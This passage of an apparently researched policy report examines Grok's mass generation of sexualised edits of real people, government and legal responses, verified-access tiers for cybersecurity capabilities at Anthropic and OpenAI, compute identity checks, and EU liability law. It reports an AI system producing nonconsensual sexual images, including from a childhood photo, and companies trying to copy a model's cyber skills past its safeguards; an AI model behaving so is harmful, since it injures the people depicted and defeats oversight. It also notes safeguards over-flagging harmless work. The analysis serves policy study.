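Conger and colleagues report that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many. But the first period includes 29 and 30 December, when X had already introduced the editing feature. CCDH's total also covers those two days, so subtracting the Times's total from it gives a rough estimate for them.

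| Period | What had changed | Images of all kinds per day |
|---|---|---|
| 22 to 28 December | Nothing yet | 13,000 to 27,000 |
| 29 and 30 December | X had introduced the editing feature | 60,000 to 110,000 |
| 31 December to 8 January | Musk had shared his picture | About 490,000 |

On these figures, daily volume rose by a factor of two to nine when the feature arrived, then by another factor of four to eight after Musk's posts. These ranges allow for the Times's rounding, but they are valid only if both organisations counted the same posts. The middle row is the small difference between two large totals, so a modest inconsistency between the counts could change it a lot. The order of events still fits the idea that an easier tool started the increase and imitation multiplied it.

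Weak safeguards and public posting can't explain the timing, because both were already present in May, when Grok was undressing people in photos, but they still mattered. If Grok had refused, even a million requests would have produced no pictures, and the account's behaviour after 14 January suggests that xAI could have blocked most of the bikini requests earlier. Public posting helped the practice to spread, because each picture appeared under the request that had produced it. Anybody who scrolled past could see that the request had worked, copy its wording and conclude that other people found the practice acceptable.

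Musk's posts coincided with New Year's Eve, when many people were posting photographs, and news coverage followed within days. The published totals can't separate these influences. xAI could separate them better using its own records, by comparing how often the same users asked for sexual edits before and after they got the new feature, and by counting how many of them had just viewed someone else's sexual edit.

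### Whether payment kept people out

The subscriber limit is a natural test of whether requiring payment reduces misuse. Conger and colleagues write that it significantly reduced the number of images, but they give no figure. Outsiders could count only the images that Grok posted publicly. Users who moved to the free app could make the same images without being counted, so the total number of images probably fell less than the number on X.

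Requiring payment plausibly deters people copying a joke more than people determined to humiliate someone. It also links each request to a payment card, which may discourage those who fear the police. But sites built to undress people in photos charge fees and still find customers, so a price alone won't stop the most motivated users. Charging also gives the provider income from the misuse, and so a reason to tolerate it.

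### Older ways to make the same pictures

People could make sexualised images of real people before Grok's image editor existed. "Nudify" sites already made fake nudes from clothed photos, usually for a fee, and people with a suitable computer could run an open-weight image model privately. Those without the skill could ask somebody else. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examines a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where some users request sexual images of real people and others make them. On X, Grok fulfilled such requests within moments and in front of a much larger audience.

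Oh calculated that Grok was making 84 times as many sexualised images an hour as the top five deepfake websites combined. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the biggest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to research cited by Conger and colleagues.

These comparisons are biased towards finding Grok exceptional, because researchers can count public posts but not the images that nudify sites send privately to customers. Leading nudify sites drew more than 38 million visits in October 2026, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). If one visit in ten produced one image, that would be 3.8 million images a month. Grok's total is still remarkable for 11 days of activity by one account, but private sites may produce a similar number over a longer period.

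Grok therefore added little to what a determined abuser could already do. Its main effect was probably to draw in people who would never have looked for a nudify site, paid for one or installed a model. The people who made images with stolen Azure keys, by contrast, had sought out a special tool. Grok also made the images more harmful in one respect, because it could deliver them directly to the victim and the victim's followers.

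### Investigations and lawsuits

Some governments acted within days. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia blocked it the next day, and the Philippines followed that week. All three restored access by 1 February, after X or xAI promised or introduced safeguards. X introduced its rule against revealing clothing on 14 January, which suggests that pressure from governments worked, though advertisers, victims and other regulators were also complaining at the time.

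Formal investigations have been much slower. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened one on 12 January. Its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), was still marked "open" after an October update that narrowed the inquiry to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases ask a court to have a site blocked.

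Ofcom's powers depend partly on how people use a chatbot. The law firm Katten says an AI picture shared on a social network falls under the same rules as one made by a person. A chatbot that interacts only with its user is exempt if it doesn't search multiple websites and can't generate pornography. Posting the images publicly on X helped them spread, but it also made them clearly subject to the law.

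The European Commission's investigation of X under the Digital Services Act was also undecided in early December. The Act obliges very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. The service had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. If these figures are right, xAI had little capacity to test a new feature before release.

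Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok's image generation had broken Canadian privacy law. In France, police searched X's Paris offices in February, and prosecutors summoned Musk to a hearing in April, but he did not attend. Irish police had 244 investigations open by March, about half of them involving child abuse material.

In the US, Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in January over sexualised pictures of her, including one based on a childhood photo. The city of Baltimore and three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March, and a British MP, Jess Asato, brought a claim in June. The plaintiffs generally argue that xAI designed or supervised Grok badly, which would make the provider responsible as well as the user.

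### New laws, and what they require of providers

Britain made it a crime to create these images without consent, and the offence came into force during the January outcry. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) notes that the US and UK now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours. Removal limits the spread, but it comes after the harm has begun and usually depends on the victim finding the picture.

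Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited companies from offering or using an AI system that makes realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text of the ban, which also covers child abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

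A general image generator can stay on the market if it has adequate safeguards. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. A provider can't easily verify that a person in an uploaded photo has consented, so the simplest way to comply is to refuse all intimate images of identifiable people. This would inconvenience the few adults who want such images of themselves.

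The ban may not cover many of the images Grok made. A woman in an ordinary bikini isn't showing her intimate parts or taking part in a sexual act, yet bikini pictures were central to the episode and are included in the three million. The Commission's guidelines might settle how the ban treats transparent clothing or sexual poses, but they are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

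A safeguard also has to work at a very large scale. If Grok had kept receiving requests at its January rate, and 65% of them were for sexualised images, a filter that stopped 95% of those would still have let through about 16,000 a day. Filters that check the finished picture would prevent users from getting round a rule by naming a different garment, such as a leotard. xAI could also suspend users after repeated attempts, or let people prevent others from editing their photos. Releasing the feature to a small group first would have taken little effort, and xAI would probably have learned from a few days of requests what people wanted it for.

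None of these measures works on sites built to undress people in images. Nine of the ten most popular were still online in the EU on the day the ban took effect, according to research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament. One day is too soon to judge a law, but many of these sites operate from outside the EU, and their owners may ignore its fines. The ban also doesn't provide a way to add safeguards to open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover misuse of those models and "gateway" sites, which place links to nudify tools beside a named person's portrait. They found portraits of 22 members of the European Parliament on such pages.

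Shultz and colleagues also want to put duties on the businesses that nudify sites need, such as app stores, payment companies and web hosts. The Commission has taken a step towards this by asking Apple, Google and Meta how they stop these tools from spreading. Some evidence suggests the approach can work. Mr. Deepfakes closed in May 2025, and its operators blamed a service provider that had stopped working with the site.

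## Admitting only verified users to riskier capabilities

xAI's subscriber limit on Grok let in anyone willing to pay. A provider can be choosier, asking customers who they are and why they want a capability before it unlocks the riskiest ones. Under this arrangement, called graded access, most people get a restricted service and approved users get a fuller one. Microsoft's application process for face recognition was an early version.

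Limiting a capability to verified users makes most sense when it is valuable to honest people but dangerous in the wrong hands. Few people have a good reason to turn a stranger's photograph into a fake nude, so a provider loses little by refusing everyone. But a bank's security tester and a criminal may both ask a model to help break into the bank's computers. If the provider refuses both, the bank is less likely to find its weak points before a criminal does.

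Limiting riskier capabilities to verified users builds on "structured access". *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed that developers keep dangerous AI systems on their own computers and let people use them remotely. The developer has to restrict what users can do and stop them from removing the restrictions by altering or reverse-engineering the system. A cloud service makes both easier because users never have the model's files. Verification adds a judgement about the user, so two customers can send the same request and get different answers.

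### One model under two names

Anthropic sells its most capable public model in two versions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is generally available, while Mythos is for approved users in cybersecurity and biomedical research. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

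When Fable's safeguards flag a request, a weaker model often answers it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications send flagged cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Claude Opus 5. Developers who use the API have to set up this fallback themselves. With this fallback, a student who asks how a well-known software flaw works may still get a useful explanation instead of a refusal.

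The safeguards also catch harmless requests, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the June announcement of the first models in this series, acknowledges. It reports that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes unrelated work such as writing marketing copy, so a security team would probably trigger the safeguards much more often. Anthropic has since changed the biology safeguards to reduce false alarms, and the June figure may not apply to Fable 5.2.

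Outside the restricted subjects, the safeguards seem to reduce performance very little. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work by AI agents, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and Opus 5.5, without safeguards, scored 67.6%. Anthropic's comparison omits Fable with its safeguards on, so it doesn't show how much they reduce cybersecurity performance.

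### Getting approved by Anthropic

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a scheme through which security professionals can apply for fewer restrictions. The scheme used to have one level of access, but has had three since October. In the table, an "exploit" is a program or method that takes advantage of a software flaw.

| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | Users allowed | Target for a decision |
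|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised high-risk tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

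An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work.

Red Team Access also requires proof that the applicant does this work professionally. A testing firm can qualify with one independent credential, such as a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, for reporting a flaw. A smaller firm without such a credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent test report, work agreement or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check at the source, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access.

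Approval doesn't remove every restriction. Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it stops working) in every tier, and the biology safeguards stay on. The company normally requires approved users to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse, and it can withdraw access at any time.

Anthropic also limits what approved firms can offer others. By default, firms may use the programme only on their own products and systems. With separate approval, they can work for clients who receive finished reports but never prompt the model. Anthropic accepts some defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model, but it does not yet accept products that let customers prompt it. That would let unverified people use the restricted abilities through a verified firm, much as resellers do with ordinary accounts.

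### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. The company later added tiers for people willing to provide more proof that they defend computer systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI now calls the program Daybreak Access and divides it into Blue and Red tiers.

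Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual applicants go through a government ID check. OpenAI also requires them to have a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in by using a secret that nobody can copy to another machine. Organisations go through a separate process.

Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on the models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI's more powerful Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has Daybreak Red. Organisations with Daybreak Red can also use a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, but need further approval for its successor, GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI may still block a request that looks too risky, slow it down or send it to another model.

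There is little public evidence of how well either scheme sorts applicants. Anthropic's guide to its programme gives target times for decisions but no counts of applications, approvals or refusals. OpenAI discloses one error, a technical fault in its verification process. It removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue users and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of success. It doesn't say how many people this affected, or whether the fault had let in anyone OpenAI should have refused.

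A security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) describes being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved the same afternoon, though one person's experience doesn't show how long approval usually takes. This was soon after Anthropic's programme began, before it had three tiers. Anthropic now warns that high demand is delaying reviews for Red Team Access.

### Identity checks for cloud computing

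A person who rents enough computing power can train their own model, and Anthropic or OpenAI has no say in how they use it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) therefore proposed identity checks by the companies that rent out processors. "Know your customer" is a banking term for checking who clients are before doing business with them.

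Egan and Heim want the US government to begin by setting a threshold of computing power that covers developers of the most advanced models but few others. The threshold would have to change over time, since developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities from less computing power. The government would then tell providers which records to keep and which customers to report, and build the expertise to run and enforce the scheme. It would also seek agreement with other countries, because customers could otherwise avoid the checks by renting processors abroad.

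A broad version of this idea has been stuck at the proposal stage. Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) explains that the US Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 to carry out presidential orders from 2021 and 2023. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), American cloud companies would have had to verify their foreign customers' identities and report certain foreign transactions that could lead to the training of large AI models. The AGORA database of AI policy documents listed the proposal as not enacted in March 2025, in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a blog post by the identity-checking company VOVE ID, still treated it as unfinished in 2026.

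Export controls have made some narrower requirements law. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attached customer checks to some licences for exporting advanced chips. The recipient must screen the people who use the chips remotely. The licence applicant must list any remote users who are based in one of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, or who belong to a company headquartered in one of them.

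A second rule took effect on 19 November. Since 2009, BIS had held that renting out computing power over the internet didn't count as an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that couldn't buy certain chips could therefore rent access to them in another country's data centre. BIS (2026) describes the new rule as a way to stop companies from getting round the restrictions in this way.

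The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold.

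Computing power in linked data centres is added together, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading work across several sites. Data centres that already serve such companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Operators will need to know where their customers' parent companies are based. This is a kind of identity check, but it covers nationality rather than intentions, so it does not affect an American fraudster who rents the same chips.

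### Who gets left out

Verification can favour people who already have an employer, a track record and the right nationality. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) raises the question of how a diverse range of researchers can get fair access to restricted models without deepening inequalities in AI research.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules both give grounds for this concern. Anthropic doesn't offer Red Team Access to individuals, however skilled they are. A testing firm founded six months ago can't use the route for smaller firms, although it could still qualify with a recent CVE credit. A European company that wants to run the riskiest tests on a power grid needs approval from an American company working with the US government. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff can't override a failed identity check or explain why it failed.

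Many people don't need special access to Anthropic's models. The generally available ones can review code and fix known flaws, and individuals can apply for Defense Access and, if refused, reapply after seven days. These options serve routine defence well, but they are less useful to independent researchers looking for unknown flaws. Confirming that a flaw is serious can require a working exploit, and Anthropic puts exploit development in a tier that individuals can't join.

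Providers could admit more independent researchers by letting a university or a security organisation vouch for them. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* recommends that universities and companies agree on standard procedures for granting access, and suggests that the US National AI Research Resource could set them, but an American body might do little for applicants elsewhere. Providers could also publish refusal rates by country and size of organisation, which would show whether the problem is as serious as critics fear.

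### What applicants have to reveal

An applicant to Anthropic's programme may submit a passport, a selfie and a description of confidential work. The prompts they send once admitted can be even more sensitive. If a security tester asks Claude about an unfixed vulnerability in a hospital's network, anyone who stole the stored conversation could use it to attack the hospital.

Anthropic by default keeps data from Fable for 30 days for safety monitoring, even if users refuse to be verified. It plans to let eligible organisations store prompts and answers in cloud systems they control, where automated monitoring would check them. Anthropic would then hold less sensitive material, but the system isn't generally available yet. In the meantime, some organisations are exempt from data retention, which protects their clients but makes misuse by their staff harder to investigate.

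A provider could also have a specialist company check identity documents, delete them and pass on only the result, which would protect applicants from a later theft of passport scans. This wouldn't help a researcher who can't safely reveal their name to anyone, such as a dissident who studies their government's spyware. They might have to work through an organisation that the provider trusts.

### False and borrowed identities

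An identity check can establish that a person exists, but a criminal may use somebody else's documents or pay an approved person for access. An approved organisation can also employ someone dishonest. When OpenAI introduced an earlier ID check in 2025, the analyst Litan told IT Brew (2025) that it verified organisations rather than each user.

Providers can tie access to particular people and machines, and enforce some of these conditions with software. For Defense Access, Anthropic's developer console currently accepts only API keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December it will accept no keys at all. The two higher tiers already require customers to disable API keys. These rules limit the damage from leaked keys. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts API requests only from internet addresses on an approved list, so a stolen login is less useful on another network.

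Other conditions rely on applicants to tell the truth. Organisations that want Red Team Access tell Anthropic that they carry out background checks and control their staff's devices, but a careless firm could say so without doing it. Under OpenAI's terms, an organisation's answers on the application form become part of its contract. This gives OpenAI grounds to act if it discovers that the organisation lied, but doesn't help it detect the lie.

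An imperfect check can still make monitoring much easier. Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 20 are criminals. The provider stops 18 of the criminals and wrongly refuses 30 honest applicants, which leaves 952 approved users, two of them criminals. Its investigators can then concentrate on 952 people whose intended work they know, instead of searching for attackers among millions of strangers. If a team that applied to test its own company's website starts scanning a hospital's network, they have a strong reason to investigate. Javadi and colleagues' monitoring proposal had no such statement of purpose to compare with a customer's behaviour. The drawback of the check is that it denies 30 honest people the capabilities they applied for.

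### Moving to open-weight models

Verifying users can't restrict someone who has already downloaded a capable model. Open-weight models generally trail the strongest hosted ones, so limiting a capability to verified users delays its spread but rarely prevents it permanently.

Even a short delay in access can mean a large difference in ability. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, scored 61.7% on CyScenarioBench, about 15 percentage points below its November successor. Anthropic ran these tests itself, on tasks it created, and progress may not continue at that pace. Still, the results suggest that an attacker whose model is six months behind could be at a considerable disadvantage.

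The value of the delay depends on how defenders use it. Suppose approved testers get a model in March that finds a new class of flaw, and an open-weight model can do the same by September. A software company that takes two months to find and fix its flaws finishes in May, but one that takes nine months finishes in December and is exposed for three months to anyone with the open-weight model. Slow approvals use up part of the head start, so a long queue for Red Team Access weakens security as well as inconveniencing applicants.

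It is hard to tell how often misusers switch to open-weight models when a provider blocks them. Guru and colleagues studied what people did with Claude before Anthropic banned them, so their study can't show where those people went next. In the distillation cases, Alibaba and Zhipu moved to other hosted accounts or models, Alibaba in response to a ban and Zhipu in response to Fable's safeguards. But Anthropic is much more likely to notice people who come back to Claude than those who start running a model on their own computers.

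Safeguards on a hosted model can also delay open-weight models from gaining the same skills, provided that developers can't learn those skills from a less protected source. Zhipu, which publishes open-weight models, failed to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills. If it had succeeded, people might soon have been able to download a model with those skills.

People who make sexual images can more easily switch to open-weight models, because many of the image models run on a good home computer. A large language model such as Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight specialised processors, such as H100s. Renting eight H100s is much cheaper than buying them, and eight have only about 1% of the processing performance needed to trigger the November export rule, so the rule would not stop a small criminal group from renting the hardware to run such a model, wherever it was based.

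Companies that host open-weight models could monitor their customers or verify those who want help with attacks. These measures would cover people who use a ready-made service for convenience, but not those who rent processors and install the model themselves.

Providers should also review their restrictions as open-weight models improve. If a downloadable model can develop a certain kind of exploit as well as Anthropic's Mythos can, an identity check for that work burdens honest testers without keeping the ability from criminals. Anthropic could then unlock that ability for everyone and require verification only for abilities that people can't yet get elsewhere.

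## Legal responsibility when a customer misuses a service

A customer may use a service to break the law even after the provider has checked its identity and purpose. The customer is responsible for its own conduct, but a regulator or an injured person may also want to hold the provider responsible. In the European Union, the outcome depends mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the AI Act, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online intermediaries.

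Cobbe and Singh (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Service: Legal Responsibilities, Liabilities, and Policy Challenges*, argued that providers often share responsibility for personal data with their customers. They also concluded that EU law doesn't protect providers from liability when customers act illegally. The paper predates the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, but recent court rulings have mostly strengthened both conclusions.

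### Who is responsible for personal data

Suppose a clothes shop in Spain connects a general vision service to its cameras so that staff can greet members of its loyalty scheme by name. The shop uploads the members' photographs, and the service compares the face vector of everyone at the door with the members' face vectors. Of the 2,000 people who come in each day, 100 are members.

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on a controller's instructions. The controller has most of the duties, including having a lawful reason for the processing. The shop is clearly a controller. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) treats the decision to use an AI system as a decision about the purposes and means of processing, so the shop can't avoid responsibility by pointing out that the model did the processing.

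The provider's role depends on what it does with the pictures. If it only compares faces and returns the results, it is probably a processor. If it also uses the pictures to improve its model, it has a purpose of its own and becomes a controller for that use. The two companies may be joint controllers if both influence how the processing works, such as when the provider decides how long to keep the vectors.

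Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applies a law derived from the GDPR. The ICO's *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain* explains that each company's role depends on what happens in practice, so calling the provider a processor in the contract isn't enough to make it one. According to ABI, a British professional association, the ICO found that organisations using closed-access models may lack meaningful control over the processing, in which case they and the developer are likely to be joint controllers.

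The shop also needs a lawful reason to identify people by their faces, because the GDPR gives extra protection to biometric data used for this purpose. Members could give explicit consent when they join the scheme. The other 1,900 visitors have not consented, and the service has to analyse their faces before it can tell that they aren't members. The shop could avoid analysing non-members' faces by putting the camera at a separate counter for members who want to use it, or by asking members to scan a card instead.

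### Monitoring before anyone can consent

Javadi and colleagues point out that a provider decides why and how to monitor its customers for misuse, so it is likely to be the controller for that monitoring even if it is only a processor for everything else. Totals such as requests per hour are unlikely to be personal data, but IP addresses and pictures of people often are.

Some of the pictures will contain sensitive data, such as signs of a person's health or religion. Javadi and colleagues think the provider would probably need explicit consent from the people concerned. But to ask them, it would first have to process the pictures to find out who they are. It also may not know which pictures are sensitive until it has examined them.

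The same researchers proposed counting faces by clustering their vectors, which is a borderline case. The extra protection covers biometric data used to identify a person uniquely. A provider that only counts faces could argue that it identifies nobody, but a cautious provider would still treat the vectors as sensitive.

Legislators could solve this problem, because the GDPR allows companies to process sensitive data for reasons of substantial public interest if a law provides for it and includes safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, gives companies specific permission of this kind, but only when using the data is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, not misuse. Companies must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards.

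The same regulation bans AI systems that make intimate images without consent. Its preamble suggests that providers who keep control of such systems could track and report misuse, but only in full compliance with privacy law. It doesn't explain how they could do so without consent.

Anthropic and other providers openly examine what customers send, though it is unclear whether a court would approve. A provider can lower its legal risk by checking usage totals first and reading content only when the totals look suspicious. This exposes fewer people's data, but the provider still needs a lawful reason to look at it.

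### Whether a provider is better off not looking

Under the EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000, a company that stored information for its users was not liable for illegal material it didn't know about. Once it knew, it had to remove the material quickly. Javadi and colleagues feared that this would encourage AI providers to "play dumb". A provider that monitored its customers might discover something illegal and have to act, or become too actively involved to qualify for the exemption from liability.

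The DSA has since replaced these rules. *The hosting defence* (Cowper-Coles and Mountain, 2026) describes the exemption as largely unchanged, but the DSA added explicit protection for companies that investigate voluntarily.

| DSA article | Rule | Effect on an intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (hosting) | No liability for a user's stored information unless the company knows of illegality and fails to act quickly | If it finds something illegal, it must act |
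| 7 (voluntary investigation) | A company doesn't lose the exemption solely because it investigates diligently and in good faith | It can look for misuse more safely |
| 8 (general monitoring) | No general duty to monitor users' information or search for illegal activity | It can usually choose not to look |

Article 7 gives companies less reason to avoid looking for misuse, but some reason remains, because a company that looks may find something it has to deal with. Ignorance is not a complete defence, because in a claim for damages the exemption also fails if the company was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent. A provider whose staff ignored repeated alerts about an account might have trouble showing that it was unaware.

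Article 8 also makes it harder to solve the consent problem through legislation. A law that required providers to monitor all their customers might give them a lawful reason to process sensitive data, but it would conflict with Article 8 if their services count as intermediaries. Narrower orders are possible. In June 2026 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about a French rule that can stop driving apps from sharing the locations of certain police checks. Church (2026) explains in *EU – The end of the hosting defence as we know it* that the court did not regard this as general monitoring, because the order was specific.

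### Whether the Digital Services Act covers AI services

The hosting exemption covers information that a user supplies and asks a company to store. The shop's uploaded photographs fit this description, but the answer "this is member 212" does not fit it well because the provider's model produced it. Javadi and colleagues doubted that a company offering models that classify and predict could claim to be a passive host.

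The June judgment makes the exemption harder to claim. Coyote System, one of the companies involved, runs an app that passes on drivers' warnings about the road. The CJEU's *Information society services* (2026), the court's press release, states that a host must neither know about the information nor control it. A company has control if its algorithm determines how, and in what order of priority, the information reaches others. A company whose model writes the answer seems to have at least as much control as one that sorts drivers' reports.

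The court was interpreting the old directive, not the DSA. Church sees no obvious reason for a different result under the DSA, whose preamble also treats knowledge and control as alternatives. But the DSA gives platforms new duties in return for protection, which Church notes could lead the court to decide differently.

Some AI services have those duties. The 2026 amendments refer to AI systems that qualify as very large online platforms or search engines, or that are part of one, as Grok is part of X. A popular chatbot that searches the web might qualify. The shop's vision service almost certainly wouldn't, because it returns results privately to one customer. A company with duties under the DSA could still lack the exemption for what its model generates.

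A provider that loses the exemption isn't automatically liable. If a customer uses a speech service to imitate an executive and steal money, the victim still has to show that the provider broke a legal duty, and the rules differ between EU countries.

The exemption would probably not help the provider in the shop's case anyway. In an earlier ruling about Russmedia, the operator of an online marketplace, the Court of Justice held that the hosting exemption doesn't apply to liability under the GDPR. The law firm Boyes Turner explains that the court found Russmedia to be a joint controller of the personal data in an advertisement it had not written. A vision provider could argue that it has less control than Russmedia, which published advertisements for its own commercial purposes. But if a court found the provider to be a joint controller, the hosting exemption wouldn't release it from its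 GDPR duties.

### How the AI Act divides duties

Under the AI Act, a "provider" is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into use under their own name. This may be the company that runs a hosted service or a customer that builds on it, so "legal provider" is clearer here. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work.

The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, including those intended for certain uses in hiring, education, policing and biometric identification. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the companies involved into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. The table shows which duties each company would have if a software firm built a recruitment tool on another company's language model and sold it to an employer.

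| Company | Role under the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the language model | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and give information to companies that build on it |
| Software firm | Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, check data quality, allow human oversight and have the system assessed |
| Employer | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the tool and tell applicants about it |

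A customer can also become the legal provider of a system that somebody else made. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, this happens if the customer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of a system that isn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The last case matters most for hosted services, since customers can change a system's purpose without modifying the model.

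*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that sends CVs to a general chatbot through an API and receives a ranked shortlist. Using the chatbot for this purpose makes the company the legal provider of a high-risk system, even though the chatbot's code hasn't changed.

Whether a company becomes a legal provider is less clear if it gives all its staff a general assistant and someone in human resources uses it to summarise CVs. If it does, many ordinary employers would become providers, which Schnurr thinks could defeat the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. An AI agent might also start sorting applicants while carrying out a broader task, even though nobody chose that purpose. Schnurr's paper is part of a series that received support or input from companies including Microsoft, which would benefit from narrow rules, but the ambiguity is real. In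 June the European Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exception for low-risk uses in listed areas may be narrower than many companies expect.

Lewicki and colleagues warned in 2023 that customers who became legal providers would lack the information they needed to meet their obligations. The amended Article 25 partly addresses this by requiring the original provider to share technical documentation, disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give the customer access for testing.

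But the original provider doesn't have to give this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A customer who ignores that restriction takes on the legal provider's duties without a right to the help. Another part of Article 25 requires legal providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with their suppliers about information and technical access. That part has no such exemption, and it isn't clear how the two rules apply together when a customer has broken the supplier's terms.

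### Which duties apply now

The 2026 amendments, in force since 27 July, postponed most of the high-risk rules, including Article 25. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that many of the technical standards and assessment procedures were still unfinished.

| AI Act rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Original bans on certain practices, and measures to train staff | 2 February 2025 |
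| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 |
| Most transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make intimate images without consent or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring and biometrics | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

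The shop's system would be high-risk, because it identifies people from a distance without their active involvement. If the company sold the vision service for general tasks such as labelling products, the shop would become the legal provider by using it to recognise faces, and would need to have the system assessed. If the company sold it for identifying people on camera, the company would be the legal provider and the shop would be a deployer.

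Because of the postponement, neither has to meet these high-risk requirements before December 2027. The shop might avoid them for longer, because a system lawfully in use before the deadline stays outside the high-risk rules until somebody significantly changes its design. A shop that started using a system in November 2027 could therefore have fewer duties than a competitor that installed the same kind of system two months later.

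The GDPR already applies, so the delay doesn't make the shop's plan legal today. White & Case reported after the July changes that amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation. The shop might also have a transparency duty now if it used the cameras to sort customers by age or sex, for instance to choose advertisements. Covington, a law firm, explains that deployers of systems that categorise people by their biometric data must tell the people exposed to those systems.

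### The American dispute over records and reports

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. A law known as Section 230 protects online services from most claims over content that other people provide, often even if the service knows about the content. Lawyers dispute whether the law also covers answers that a company's own model generates.

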